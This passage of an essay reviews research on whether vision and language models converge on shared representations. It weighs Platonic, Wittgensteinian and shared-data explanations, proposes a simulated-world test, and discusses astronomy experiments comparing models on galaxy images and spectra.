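*Reality and Practice*, another ICML 2026 paper, also accepts the evidence for convergence but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the mathematics, from the kernels to the PMI endpoint, concerns only relations and doesn't require an ideal object behind them. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, in which he argued that the members of a category may share only overlapping similarities, like members of a family. On this reading, vision and language models agree because people use pictures and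 words together in daily life, within the limits the physical world imposes.

The argument shows that the Platonic interpretation is optional, but relations can still be objective. A table of distances between cities contains only relations, and it describes real geography. The two readings differ more clearly in their predictions. If the shared geometry reflects human practice, it should change when practice changes. Models trained on texts from different centuries should then differ more in how they represent marriage or medicine than in how they represent rivers and stones, even if each model predicts the texts of its own time very well.

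### Shared data or a shared world

The simplest rival explanation is that models agree because they learn from much of the same human-made material. In controlled experiments, Li and colleagues found the strongest agreement between models that shared both data and tasks. They also report that versions of GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM also learned from Wikipedia and books. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* concludes that the agreement between most of the models it tested looks closer to shared data statistics than to a Platonic abstraction, but leaves the question open.

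Overlapping documents can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on separate sets of similar images, such as faces, still had similar representations. But separate datasets can still share a human origin. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary cameras record only the light that people can see, that audio formats suit human ears, and that image compression discards details people rarely notice. People also choose what to photograph and write about, usually from their own eye level. Captions add a stronger human influence, because training on them directly rewards a model for sorting pictures into the categories of the captions' language.

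The two explanations partly overlap, because the world shapes human data. Ramidi and Scharp quote Anders Søgaard's example of a hiking trip. People describing one use words like "mountain," "trail" and "camping" together because they encounter those things together. A model that learns this pattern has learned something about both human language and mountains. Usama and Chang doubt that language models converge on a model of reality, but one of their comparisons supports the other side. They note that many mammal species have similar cells for detecting edges, and attribute this to universal statistics of natural images. Those animals didn't learn from human photographs, so the shared statistics come from the world.

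#### A test that could separate them

A useful test would vary the world and the human filter separately. Ramidi and Scharp propose simulated worlds whose true properties are known, much as Wentworth did in 2021. One could add simulated reporters, each with its own habits. One reporter might describe places by what lives there, and another by color, while ignoring different details. Models would learn only from the reports, and researchers would then compare them on a common set of scenes:

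| Training data | If models converge on the world | If they only share a human-like filter |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, same reporter | High agreement | High agreement |
| Same world, different reporters | High agreement | Low agreement |
| Different worlds, same reporter | Low agreement | High agreement |

Nearly all the evidence from vision and language models belongs in the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. The second and third rows could distinguish between the explanations. Real results would probably fall between the two predictions, which would show how much each cause contributes. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, agreement in the second row should also rise as the models grow, provided the reports contain enough information. Researchers would also have to compare each model with the true state of the simulated world, because two models can agree and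 both be wrong.

Outside simulations, astronomy offers a partial test, because astronomers have independent measurements of what the models should represent. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 families of models, with about ten million to ten billion parameters, on observations of galaxies, without training them further on astronomical data. Most families came from general AI research, and some were designed for astronomy. The researchers tested whether simple linear classifiers or regressions could recover three physical properties from each representation: redshift (how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light), the total mass of the galaxy's stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass.

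Larger models represented these properties better. Borrell and colleagues also found that models whose representations contained more of the physics agreed more on nearest neighbors, but not on overall geometry as measured by CKA. This held even between images of galaxies and their spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Images and spectra share almost no simple statistics, and no one had to write captions to connect them, so this result is better evidence of a link to the physical world than the Wikipedia experiment, at least for the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis.

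Human choices still affect what these models learn, however. The general-purpose models had already learned from human-made images, and astronomers choose which galaxies to observe. Bright galaxies are easier to detect at great distances, for example, so a survey can show a link between brightness and redshift that is partly due to what the telescope can detect. Borrell and colleagues found such selection effects in the models' representations. A stricter test would train one model only on galaxy spectra and another only on galaxy images, with no photographs of things on Earth, and use separate surveys with different selection rules. If the two models still converged as each got better at recovering the galaxies' physical properties, shared human data would be a much less likely explanation.
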